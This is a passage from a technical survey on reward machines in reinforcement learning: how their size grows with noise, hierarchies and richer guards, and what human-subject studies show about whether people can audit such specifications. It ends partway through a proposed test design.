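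Preferring small machines has its own risk. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn that where events depend on one another in time, learners of minimal machines may overgeneralise and accept traces they should reject. REMAP's second proposal for the coffee robot, which had no "failed" state, overgeneralised in this way. LRM's extra arrows may also be useful for its original purpose, helping an agent that can't see its whole environment.

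Shortcuts in a learner can also add states. To save time, Hyde and Santos don't let their machines return to a state they have left, so any cycle has to be unrolled into a chain of copies. This made no difference in their tests because the tasks had no such cycles. But if the coffee robot could spill its coffee and go back for more, an ordinary machine would need one extra arrow, from "has coffee" back to "no coffee". An unrolled machine would need a new copy of both states for each spill, so traces with up to five spills could require 12 states instead of two.

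### How noisy rewards inflate a machine

Noise in the rewards can make a learned machine grow even when the task is simple. Suppose that each coffee delivery earns about 1, but the recorded reward varies by up to 0.1. On the first run, the robot delivers the coffee straight away and earns 0.97. On the second run it waits one step with the coffee and earns 1.04, and on the third it waits two steps and earns 0.99. A learner that must reproduce these rewards exactly needs three versions of the "has coffee" state, one for each waiting time. With n different waiting times and n different rewards, it needs n versions. If the robot repeats an earlier trace but earns a different reward, no ordinary reward machine can fit both runs.

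Corazza and colleagues saw this growth in their mining task, where the price of ore varies. The correct machine has five states, but JIRP kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time. It also timed out on a noisy crop-farming task. Without noise, it performed as well as the other methods on both tasks.

Their solution is the stochastic reward machine, in which each transition gives a probability distribution of rewards instead of a fixed number. The learning algorithm, SRMI, must be given a limit ε on the noise. It accepts a reward r on a transition with mean μ if |r − μ| ≤ ε. With ε = 0.1, one transition with a mean of 1 covers all three coffee deliveries, so a single "has coffee" state is enough. When a new trace doesn't fit, SRMI first tries to shift the means without changing the diagram. If that fails, it searches for a new diagram, starting with one state and adding another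 whenever no solution exists. The result is the smallest machine that fits the conflicting traces within the tolerance.

Corazza and colleagues also tested a more obvious solution, which is to replay each surprising run many times and average the rewards. It worked in the mining task but was slower than SRMI. In the farming task, it got stuck because the agent could rarely repeat exactly the same run.

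The tolerance can also hide a real difference. Suppose that clean deliveries earn anything from 0 to 1, depending on the customer's mood, while deliveries across a wet floor always earn 0.15. The noise limit is then 0.5, and one transition with a mean of 0.5 fits both kinds of delivery, so the smallest machine doesn't distinguish them. Corazza and colleagues' guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that the noise in one reward doesn't completely cover another reward with a different mean. An auditor therefore needs to know the value of ε and whether this assumption is plausible, and can't learn either from the shape of the diagram.

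Unreliable event detectors can cause similar growth. Parac and colleagues limit it by scoring each candidate machine on its length plus penalties for the traces it gets wrong, so adding a rule to fit a rare misreading doesn't improve the score. Parac and Ardon, by contrast, make their machines larger on purpose. Their language model adds physical preconditions missing from the task description, such as unlocking a drawer before opening it, so that one false "drawer open" signal can't take the machine straight to success. These safety steps make the diagram longer to read, but an auditor who removed them to simplify it would make the system less reliable.

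### How large the tested machines are

The machines in recent tests are still small. The table also includes two somewhat older sets of results for comparison.

| Source | Task | Propositions | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parac and colleagues, 2026 | Bring coffee to an office | 8 | 4 |
| Corazza and colleagues, extended version of 2025 | Mine ore and take it to market | 5 | 5 |
| Hyde and Santos, 2024 | Four office tasks | none supplied | 2 to 4, without final states |
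| Hasanbeig and colleagues | First level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge | 7 | 7 |

Seven states is also the largest size DeepSynth reached in any of Hasanbeig and colleagues' 23 benchmarks. Other recent tasks seem to be on a similar scale. The first case study that Gómez Ruiz and colleagues present as a complex task, picking up a key and opening a door, needs three states. Tests on artificial strings do include larger automata, such as the 40-state automaton of Shah and colleagues, but that one only counts the length of its input.

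Learning time helps explain why the tasks are so small. Hyde and Santos report total solving times of about 0.1 and 0.6 seconds for their two machines with two states, 4,200 seconds for the coffee-and-mail task, and 12,000 seconds (more than three hours) for the machine with four states. Their method is unusually demanding because it has to discover the relevant events itself. But Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, who supplied the propositions, also found it infeasible to learn an informative flat machine for their harder CraftWorld tasks within a two-hour limit.

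Ordinary instructions can require far larger machines than these. A robot with four independent deliveries to make, each as simple as fetching a coffee and taking it to an office, would need a flat machine with 81 states, 216 arrows and 2,520 paths to success. A rule against wet floors would add one more state and 80 more arrows, and an auditor would have to check that all 80 were there.

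## Splitting a large automaton into smaller ones

A flat reward machine needs three states for one delivery but 81 for four. In a hierarchy of reward machines, one machine can call another, much as a program calls a procedure, so a repeated task can be written once and reused. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues designed these hierarchies to make learning easier, but the hierarchies also appeal to auditors, who can read several small diagrams instead of one large one.

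### How one machine calls another

Each arrow in a hierarchy is labeled with a machine to call. It may also have a context, a Boolean formula that must hold when the call starts. An ordinary arrow counts as a call to a trivial machine that finishes immediately.

A call starts when a single label satisfies both the context and the guard on one of the called machine's first arrows, so the call and the first step of the subtask happen together. While the subtask runs, a list known as the call stack records which machine made the call and which state it will move to afterwards. When the called machine reaches its accepting state, control returns to the caller.

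A machine can't call itself, directly or through other machines, so every chain of calls ends. If any machine in the hierarchy reaches a failure state, the whole task fails. No label may start two calls that lead to different states, which is the main reason for having contexts.

The CraftWorld task Book requires paper and leather in any order, followed by a final event f. Paper and Leather are three-state machines. In Paper, the agent picks up a raw material (p) and then visits a crafting station (s). Leather is the same except that it starts with a different material (l). The Book machine has five states and five arrows. At the start it can call Paper with the context ¬l, or Leather with no context. Without ¬l, the label {p, l} would start both calls at once.

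| Label | What happens | Current machine and state | Call stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Book, "nothing made" | empty |
| {p} | Book calls Paper | Paper, "has material" | return to Book at "has paper" |
| {s} | Paper finishes | Book, "has paper" | empty |
| {l} | Book calls Leather | Leather, "has material" | return to Book at "has both" |
| {s} | Leather finishes | Book, "has both" | empty |
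| {f} | Book takes an ordinary arrow | Book, "done" | empty |

Suppose the agent picks up both materials first, which gives the trace {p}, {l}, {s}, {s}, {f}. The label {l} now arrives while Paper is running, and Paper has no arrow for it. The first {s} finishes Paper, and the last two labels have no effect, so the task stays incomplete. A person who read the three diagrams as "make paper and leather in any order" would probably expect this trace to succeed. It fails because the formalism allows only one subtask to run at a time, and none of the diagrams show this rule.

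### How much a hierarchy saves

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine. They build it by replacing each call with a copy of the called machine, starting from the bottom level. They also prove that the flat machine can be exponentially larger than the hierarchy.

Their example is a stack of h machines, each with three states in a row. The bottom machine waits for event a and then event b. Every other machine calls the one below it twice. The hierarchy has 3h states and 2h arrows in total. Flattening doubles the number of arrows at each level, so the flat machine has 2^h arrows and 2^h + 1 states. With ten levels, the hierarchy has 20 arrows and the flat machine has 1,024. Merging states cannot shrink the flat machine, because it is a single chain in which each state marks a different amount of progress.

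The 20 arrows are quick to read, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to see that they require a followed by b 512 times. If one of the upper machines called the one below it three times instead of twice, the requirement would rise to 768. An auditor could easily overlook the extra arrow.

A hierarchy can also be larger than the equivalent flat machine. If every machine has two states and calls the one below it once, ten levels contain 20 states and ten arrows, but the flat machine has two states and one arrow. As a rule of thumb, a hierarchy saves space when its parts are reused, meaning that the machines on one level make more calls than there are machines on the level below.

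The CraftWorld tasks don't reuse their parts much. The table below shows the flattening construction applied to the correct machines for three of these tasks, without lava. BookQuill requires a book and a quill in any order. Cake requires batter, then a bucket of milk and sugar in any order, then a final event.

| Task | Machines | States in the hierarchy | Arrows in the hierarchy | States when flat | Arrows when flat |
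|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| BookQuill | 5 | 20 | 18 | 24 | 28 |
| Cake | 6 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 16 |

The flat figures are upper limits because some states can be merged afterwards. Book's flat machine, for example, shrinks to eight states and eight arrows. For Book and Cake, the hierarchy is therefore larger in total than the flat machine, but the auditor never has to read a diagram with more than five states.

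Hierarchies also don't prevent the growth caused by tasks that can be done in any order. For the four deliveries, the top machine has to track which ones are complete, so it needs 2⁴ = 16 states and 32 arrows. The delivery machines add 12 states and eight arrows. The total of 28 states and 40 arrows is much smaller than the single automaton's 81 states and 216 arrows, but the number of states in the top machine still doubles with each new delivery. The two designs also reward different behaviour, because the hierarchy ignores progress on one delivery while another is under way.

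### Learning a hierarchy

LHRM, the learning method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, works through a set of tasks from simple to complex. It first learns machines that call no others. Once the agent performs these tasks well enough, the method moves to the next level, where new machines can call the finished ones. For each task, it searches for the smallest top-level machine that fits the recorded traces.

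In the open grid without lava, learning the top machine took an average of 191 seconds for Book, 18 for BookQuill and 75 for Cake. Learning Cake with all of its parts took about 96 seconds. The researchers could not learn an informative flat machine for these tasks in two hours. DeepSynth returned flat machines for such tasks, but they averaged roughly 93 to 119 arrows. A correct flat machine for Cake needs at most 15 states and 16 arrows, so an enormous target can't explain the difficulty. Learning in small steps seems to have mattered more.

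LHRM slows down as the number of available parts grows, because each arrow could call any of them. When the researchers restricted it to the parts each task needs, learning in CraftWorld was five to seven times faster. The learning time for the slowest task, Map, fell from 549 seconds to 64.

This restriction requires somebody to know the right parts in advance. Even without it, LHRM assumes that people provide the tasks and the level of each one. The part called Paper exists because the researchers made paper a task. If the learner had received only traces of finished books, nothing would have led it to divide the work that way. So these experiments show that a program can fill in a decomposition people have chosen, but not that it can find one people would understand.

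The results also suggest that the top machine can omit prohibitions. BookQuill's top machine averaged four states and four arrows both with and without lava in the grid. Four arrows are just enough for the calls to Book and Quill, so the rule against lava was presumably enforced inside the parts, where an auditor who read only the top machine would not see it.

### Running small machines in parallel

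Several machines can also run on the same trace, with their weighted rewards added up, as in the framework of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues. A task with ten items in any order then needs ten two-state machines, with 20 states and ten arrows in total, compared with 1,024 states and 5,120 arrows in a flat machine. Unlike a hierarchy, parallel machines can record progress on several subtasks at once.

The difficulty is how the rewards combine. Suppose we split the coffee robot's task in two. One machine gives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and ignores the floor. The other has the states "dry" and "wet", and gives a penalty the first time the robot touches a wet floor. The table compares total rewards under two possible penalties.

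| Behaviour | Original machine | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers coffee on dry floors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses a wet floor, then delivers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crosses a wet floor, never delivers | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Delivers, then crosses a wet floor | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A penalty of 0.5 is too small to enforce "never" when the only route to the office is wet, because the robot does better by crossing it than by staying still. A penalty of 1 makes the two equally good, so the owner would need a penalty above 1 to discourage the crossing. Both diagrams look the same whatever the penalty is, so an auditor has to read the weights as carefully as the arrows.

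Adding the machines' rewards together rewards the robot for each item separately, so rewarding it only for a complete set requires another rule that checks the states of all ten machines. That rule may be short, but people have to audit it too.

### Guards that cover more

Some recent designs keep a single machine but make its arrows more expressive. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses first-order logic, which can refer to groups of objects. In its grid world, one arrow can require "any blue checkpoint" or "all yellow checkpoints". An "any" condition replaces several arrows with one, and an "all" condition also saves states, because an ordinary machine needs a separate state for each set of checkpoints visited so far.

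They tested this on a task that required the agent to visit any blue checkpoint, then all the yellow ones, then checkpoint 7 and finally the goal. Their method learned a correct machine. A method limited to ordinary propositions ran out of time, although the machine it needed for two checkpoints of each colour had only two more states and twice as many arrows. The researchers also reused a machine for visiting all yellow checkpoints, unchanged, in grids with four and six of them.

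A buffer now holds the information that used to be in the states. It stores everything the agent has observed since entering the current machine state. An "all" condition holds once every object in the group appears in the buffer. The buffer empties at each transition, so a yellow checkpoint visited before the blue one doesn't count. All other conditions refer only to the latest step.

A single guard can combine these two time scales. Suppose the coffee robot has to collect all its ingredients, and the guard is "all ingredients and ¬w". The ingredients condition covers the whole period since the robot entered the state, but ¬w covers only the step on which it collects the last ingredient. The robot could have crossed a wet floor on every earlier step, which "all ingredients and no wet floor" would rule out in ordinary English.

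The meaning of "all" also depends on a list of objects that isn't in the diagram. In Ardon and colleagues' method, the program compiles this list from the recorded traces, so it may omit objects the agent never encountered. First-order guards and hierarchies also aren't interchangeable, because a hierarchy can't break an "all" condition into parts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function. Its guards are formulas about the raw state of the environment. Instead of c for "at the coffee machine", a guard might be 3 ≤ x < 4 ∧ 2 ≤ y < 3, where x and y are the robot's coordinates. The learner receives a template for guards of this form and finds numbers that fit the observed rewards. It returns a machine with the fewest states for a given number of guards per state.

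This helps an auditor, because a mistake that would otherwise be hidden in the detector, such as a coffee machine in the wrong place, is now in the diagram. But the auditor needs a map to notice it, and the guards can be long. Krug and Neider combine each box with the negations of all the other boxes at the same state, so that two guards never hold at once. With two coordinates and three guards, each guard contains 12 inequalities, or 36 for one machine state.

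The exact numbers may also be partly arbitrary. If every recorded run touched the puddle at x = 5, the boxes 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ x < 9 could fit the data equally well. Where no guard applies, the program adds a self-loop with a reward of 0, so a wet area the robot never visited may look the same as ordinary floor.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also write their propositions in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how measurements change over time. A single proposition can therefore stand for "the car has kept a safe distance recently". This removes states that would otherwise track time, but the auditor then has to check the formula and its time window.

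### Adding a stack or counters

A flat machine with finitely many states cannot express every task. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must find treasure in a maze and then return by exactly the same route. An ordinary machine would need a separate state for each route, and there are over a million routes of ten moves in four directions. The paper's pushdown reward machine has only four states. It adds each outward move to the top of a stack and removes the top move when the agent reverses it on the way back.

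A hierarchy also has a stack, but uses it only for calls. Circular calls are forbidden, so the number of calls in progress can't exceed the number of levels. This is why, as Varricchione and colleagues point out, hierarchies can't express every task that a pushdown machine can.

To follow a trace through a pushdown machine, a reader has to track the stack as well as the current state. This is manageable in the maze because only the top item determines the correct next move. Agents also benefited from this. Those that could see only the top item learned to solve mazes of up to 20 by 20 squares, while those that could see the whole stack learned to solve only the 5 by 5 maze.

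Counting reward automata use counters instead of a stack, which suits tasks such as "see A several times, then see C the same number of times". They can also handle the maze, but only by encoding the route as a number. In Varricchione and colleagues' version, the four directions are the digits 0 to 3, and each move adds its digit multiplied by the next power of four. The route right, left, down becomes 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 16 = 27. A person who saw 27 would have to decode it to find out where the agent had been.

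A machine with two or more counters can compute anything a computer program can, so no algorithm can always determine whether such a machine will ever give a reward, or whether two such machines give the same rewards.

| Design | What it saves | What the reader has to track instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | copies of a repeated subtask | the call stack, contexts, and failures inside parts |
| Parallel machines | states for combinations of progress | weights and the way rewards combine |
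| First-order guards | arrows and states for groups of similar objects | the list of objects and the buffer |
| Guards over raw states | the labelling function | numerical ranges and a map |
| Stack | a state for each remembered sequence | the contents of the stack |
| Counters | a state for each count | the values and what they encode |

All of these designs make the drawing smaller by moving information elsewhere, so we can't tell from the number of states and arrows whether one of them is easier to audit than a flat machine. Finding out requires experiments with readers, and the few on nested diagrams concern other kinds of model.

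### Faults between correct parts

Each diagram in a hierarchy can look right to an auditor who checks them one at a time, even when the combination is wrong. In the coffee robot example, suppose a part called Deliver is the correct four-state coffee machine, including the arrows that lead to "failed" on w. The top machine has two states and one arrow, which calls Deliver with the context ¬w. That context looks like a sensible extra precaution against starting a delivery on a wet floor.

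Now consider the trace {w}, {c}, {o}, in which the robot crosses a wet floor before it fetches the coffee. The correct reward is 0. In the hierarchy, the following happens:

1. On {w}, Deliver has an arrow to "failed", but the robot isn't in Deliver yet. The context ¬w is false, so the call can't start, and the top machine stays where it is.
2. On {c}, the context is true and Deliver can take its first arrow. The call starts, and Deliver moves to "has coffee".
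3. On {o}, Deliver reaches "done" and returns control to the top machine, which finishes and gives a reward of 1.

The extra precaution has switched off the prohibition until the robot fetches coffee. After that the prohibition works normally, because a context applies only when the call starts. The trace {c}, {w}, {o} still ends in failure, so an auditor who tested only that trace would find nothing wrong. Removing the context repairs the hierarchy, since {w} can then start the call and lead straight to "failed".

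The fault is easier to see in the flattened machine, which has an arrow from "has coffee" to "failed" but none from "no coffee" to "failed", so it has three arrows instead of four. For a hierarchy this small, the auditor would do better to read the flat version.

A reader who flattens a hierarchy by hand or in their head could change the task by mistake. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show that copying a part into its caller can do this if the part ever returns to its first state, because the copied context then applies on every return, although in the hierarchy it applied only once. Their construction avoids this by adding a second copy of the first state, without the context.

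The rule that failures are global can mislead people too. Suppose the building has two coffee machines, and the owner wants the robot to try the second if its first attempt fails. A designer might draw a part for each attempt, with its own "failed" state. In a hierarchy, the first failure ends the whole task, so the second attempt never begins. Programmers may expect this design to work because they are used to procedures that report a failure and let the caller try something else.

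If a reused machine such as Deliver wrongly rewards deliveries to a wet office, every machine that calls it inherits the fault. In the ten-level example, the bottom machine runs 512 times in a single successful trace, so a fault there could recur many times. An auditor has to find the fault only once, and one correction repairs every call. But a correction made for one caller also changes the task for all the others, so the auditor has to check each of them again.

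## Testing whether people can read the result

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can read a reward machine or any other learned automaton. The evidence we have is indirect and comes from experiments on how people read logical formulas, lists of rules, software diagrams and simpler reward functions.

Researchers who work with other formal specifications have also rarely tested whether people can read them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret such specifications. Three cited social science research to support the claim, and none tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

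The closest recent study is *ReShap* (2026), in which 50 people tried to predict the moves of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers measured accuracy, speed and trust but did not ask anyone to find a fault.

### Judging whether a formula is safe

Siu and colleagues ran their own experiment with signal temporal logic, which uses two main operators. G[0,30](φ) means that φ holds at every moment from time 0 to time 30, and F[0,30](φ) means that φ holds at some moment in that period. For the coffee robot, someone might write:

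F[0,30](c) ∧ F[0,30](o) ∧ G[0,30](¬w)

This formula requires the robot to visit the coffee machine, visit the office and stay off wet floors. But it doesn't specify the order, so a robot that goes to the office before the coffee machine satisfies the formula without delivering anything. A reader who pictures the usual route will see that it satisfies the formula, and may therefore approve the formula.

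In the experiment, 62 adults saw maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether the specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), impossible to satisfy, or satisfied by at least one losing plan. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases. The specification appeared as a raw formula, an indented English translation, or a decision tree. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

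Participants judged 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Choosing at random among the three possible answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved all of them would have scored about 50%, higher than the average participant.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. This bias is worse for a safety audit than the opposite one, because it leads readers to approve faulty specifications.

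Neither the format nor the complexity of the specifications made a significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English version. This isn't strong evidence that length doesn't affect accuracy, since the specifications contained only 17 to 49 symbols and the longer ones produced slightly more errors.

People who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who called themselves familiar with the field were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An auditor's confidence in a specification is therefore little extra reason to trust it.

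### Making readers work through examples

One remedy is to make people try out some behaviour before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this on 55 people in *STL*, a follow-up that shares the earlier paper's short title. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each participant judged whether each of ten specifications was valid.

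A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" without drawing any routes. Two other groups first had to draw routes that the specification allowed, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but drawing routes increased the time people spent from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

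The statistics for this comparison contain an error. Both the preprint and the conference version give F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.92. An F of 0.804 would give 0.45, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. Neither p-value is significant, but the groups were small, with about 15 people each after the researchers excluded those who gave up. The five-point gap between the control group and the group with feedback has a margin of error of about 11 points, so drawing routes could still have a moderate benefit.

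Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification, so many people had not understood the rules they were judging. But understanding the rules was not enough to judge them correctly. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They found examples of the good behaviour it allowed but overlooked the bad behaviour it also allowed.

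One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught. An auditor of the coffee robot could likewise imagine a robot trying to get wet, and look for a way it could do so and still earn the reward. The auditor would quickly find the fault in the altered coffee machine, which is that the machine rewards deliveries to a wet office.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the two averages that readers improved from 45% to 65%:

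| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from even guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Both groups scored 12 to 15 points above chance. The game and the length of the specifications also differed, so even these margins are only roughly comparable.

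The evidence for the affirmation bias is mixed. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of whether a specification was valid, though their study was smaller. Siu and colleagues found a pattern similar to the bias when they reanalysed data from experiments by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers decided whether a single trace satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag experiment, but in one group, participants who saw a trace that violated the formula were not significantly more often right than wrong. The finding about confidence held up in Hurley and colleagues' study, where none of the three groups was significantly more confident when right.

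### How the structure of a model affects readers

These experiments varied the length of a specification only slightly and didn't test whether splitting one into parts helps. Studies of other models have tested the effects of both length and splitting.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people online but excluded more than half, mostly for failing the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already handle simple logic.

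Some of the decision sets introduced new concepts, each standing for a combination of conditions. Adding more of these concepts slowed people by up to about 20 seconds per question. Longer or more numerous rules added about 10 seconds, and repeated terms added a few seconds at most. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

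People also took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined separately than when the rule spelled it out. This matters for hierarchies of reward machines, where a called machine such as Deliver is a named concept defined in another diagram. However, Lage and colleagues suggest the result might change if a concept appears more often. A hierarchy is most useful when its parts appear many times, so their experiment doesn't show whether names help there.

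Participants made more mistakes when judging whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed than when predicting a recommendation. Finding the fault in the altered coffee machine requires the harder kind of judgment, because people must work out whether the robot would still earn its reward if the office floor were wet.

#### Nested diagrams

The experiments closest to reward machines involve statecharts, which are state diagrams that software engineers use to describe how a program reacts to events. A statechart can group several states in a box, called a composite state, and an arrow from the edge of the box applies to every state inside it. In the coffee robot's diagram, we could draw a box around "no coffee" and "has coffee", and a single arrow from the box to "failed" would replace two. In the diagram for four deliveries, one such arrow could replace 80. This kind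 of nesting differs from one machine calling another, but both are meant to make large diagrams easier to read.

Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states*, tested that promise in five experiments. The diagrams had 10 to 25 states, and readers could look at them while answering questions such as which state would follow an event. The table shows average accuracy.

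| Readers | Subject of the diagram | With nesting | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 students | cash machine | 95% | 97% |
| 55 students | phone call | 93% | 95% |
| 178 students | cash machine | 97% | 96% |
| 178 students | phone call | 90% | 95% |
| 14 PhD students | cash machine | 68% | 80% |
| 14 PhD students | alarm clock | 79% | 87% |
| 13 students | cash machine | 91% | 92% |
| 13 students | alarm clock | 95% | 87% |
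| 24 professionals | digital watch | 75% | 64% |

Flat diagrams did better in six of the nine comparisons. When Cruz-Lemus and colleagues combined the results, flat diagrams had a small but statistically significant advantage of a third of a standard deviation.

This average is probably inflated by a reporting error. For the first cash-machine comparison, the paper lists standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.004. These are impossibly small for a six-question test on which several people made mistakes, and they are probably variances. Because they are so small, a gap of two percentage points counts as the largest effect in the analysis. If we treat the figures as variances, the combined advantage falls to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

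The nested and flat versions of the phone-call diagrams also don't describe the same behaviour, as Estivill-Castro and Hexel noticed when they reused them in *Resolving the Asymmetry of On-Exit versus On-Entry in Executable Models of Behaviour*. The flat one leaves out many transitions that the nested one implies, so it may have been easier partly because it was simpler. If we correct the variances and drop the phone-call results, the difference between nested and flat diagrams is close to zero.

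The professionals did better with nesting, but that result is uncertain too. For the same comparison, one analysis in the paper gives p < 0.001 and the combined analysis gives p = 0.088. The second value fits the reported averages and standard deviations much better. *Assessing the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams with Composite States* (Morasca, 2007), an earlier report on the professionals, found no clear improvement.

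We have no good evidence that nesting makes state diagrams easier or harder to read. Experience may matter. Estivill-Castro and Hexel report that, in earlier work, composite states helped readers who already understood them. People who plan to audit hierarchies may therefore benefit from practising on them first.

#### Explanations of reward functions

A few experiments have directly tested how well people understand rewards, though not rewards that depend on history. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared several ways to explain a reward function. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Showing people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity. Abstractions, which group related features, also worked well and reduced the workload when the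 reward was complex.

This need not conflict with the finding of Lage and colleagues that new concepts slow readers down, because their participants had to look up what each concept meant, whereas an abstraction can spare the reader some of the detail. An auditor usually has to read the detail, because the fault may be there. For example, "Deliver the coffee safely" is a good summary of both the original coffee machine and the altered one, so an auditor couldn't tell them apart from the summary alone.

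*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) measured the trade-off between understanding and workload. A program grouped the reward features at different levels of detail, and people saw the resulting explanations in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. More detailed explanations were associated with a higher workload, and explanations that distorted the reward more were associated with poorer understanding.

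They measured understanding in two ways. One was to have people rank the features by importance. The score is the number of ordered pairs that appear in both their ranking and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the coffee robot's owner cares most about delivery, then dry floors, then speed. A person who swaps the last two gets two of the three pairs right. The swapped pair counts twice in the total because each ranking orders it differently, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

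The other measure was how well people understood the behaviour the reward would produce. Distortion was related to the ranking score in both tasks, but it was related to this second measure only in the grid task. The sample-collecting task had more complicated pictures, and Sanneman and colleagues conclude that designers need to draw abstractions carefully. Similarly, an auditor could know that dry floors matter more than speed and still fail to predict the robot's route.

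### Are automata easier to read than formulas?

Supporters of reward automata could reply that the poor results with temporal logic don't apply to automata. A formula limits all the plans at once, and the reader has to imagine them. With an automaton, the reader can start at the first state and follow one label at a time. The statechart results support this. The two largest groups of students answered at least 90% of their questions correctly, which suggests people can follow events through a diagram of moderate size.

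*Visual Execution and Validation of Finite-State Machines and Pushdown Automata* (2025) describes students' difficulties with nondeterministic automata, in which several transitions may be possible at once. Many students initially assume that the rules always determine a single next state. This assumption is correct for reward machines, so their readers avoid the problem.

An automaton also gives the auditor a finite list of things to check, and a temporal logic formula has no equally simple list. The coffee robot's table has 32 entries, and the auditor can check whether each one is what the owner wants. Checking every entry could counteract the habit of stopping at the first plan that works.

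But changing the notation probably won't solve the whole problem. The English translation made no significant difference for Siu and colleagues' participants, though it should have helped if unfamiliar symbols had been their main difficulty. The participants also knew exactly what counted as winning, which made their job easier than an auditor's in that respect. The coffee robot's owner, for example, may never have considered what should happen if the office floor is wet.

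The statechart results also don't show that people can find faults, because the questions were about what the diagram does, not whether it is right. Experiments on software inspection come closer to testing this. In *Using Inspection Technology* (2000), teams searched for defects in software design documents that contained diagrams. They found an average of 43% of the defects with checklists and 58% with a method that has each inspector read from a particular point of view.

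People can therefore probably follow a trace through a reward automaton more easily than they can reason about a formula. Whether they are also better at finding faults in an automaton is an open question, and testing it would take fairly little work.

### How to test a given automaton

A useful test has to measure separately how well people predict the reward for a trace and how well they find a fault. It should also show how both abilities change as the machine grows, and whether splitting the machine helps. A reasonable design would use machines with 4, 8, 16 and 32 states, each in a flat version and a split version.

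The machines of each size should include some for tasks that need few arrows and some for tasks that need many. For example, the robot might have to collect items while avoiding wet floors, and earn its reward when it has them all. The table shows how many arrows the flat machine needs for this task if the robot collects one item at a time. The number of states excludes "failed".

| States | Arrows, fixed order | Arrows, any order |
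|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 14 | 19 |
| 16 | 30 | 47 |
| 32 | 62 | 111 |

If people cope with the fixed order at 32 states but not with the free order, the arrows are a more likely cause of difficulty than the states. To compare flat and split versions, the tester should use tasks with natural parts, such as a series of deliveries. The safest method is to write the split version first, have a program flatten it, and check that both give the same reward on every trace. Otherwise the test could repeat the problem with the phone-call diagrams.

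The readers in the test should resemble the people who will do the real audit. They need practice with guards, self-loops and, for the split versions, calls between machines. The tester should report how many people fail the practice questions, since excluding them makes the machines look easier to read.

One test is trace prediction, in which readers see a machine and a trace and give the total reward. About half of the traces should earn the reward, so they can't simply be random. If every label is equally likely at each step, at most one trace in nine earns the coffee robot's reward, because the robot soon steps on a wet floor. A reader who always answered "0" would then be right at least 89% of the time. Some traces should also include steps on which several propositions are true at once.

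In a fault-finding test, readers see the owner's instruction and a machine they haven't seen before, and decide whether to approve the machine. Half of the machines are correct, and the others contain one planted fault each, such as a missing ¬w in a guard, a missing arrow to "failed", or an arrow to the wrong state. Readers shouldn't know how many machines are faulty. Anyone who rejects a machine should also have to give a trace that receives the wrong reward, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as finding the fault.

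A person who approves every machine scores 50% on such a test but finds no faults. The tester should therefore report the share of faulty machines that people rejected for the right reason and, separately, the share of correct machines that they rejected. People should also rate their confidence in each answer, which would show whether the overconfidence that Siu and colleagues found applies to automata.

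#### How many readers the test needs

Suppose that we want to tell an accuracy of 65% from one of 75%. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each condition needs about

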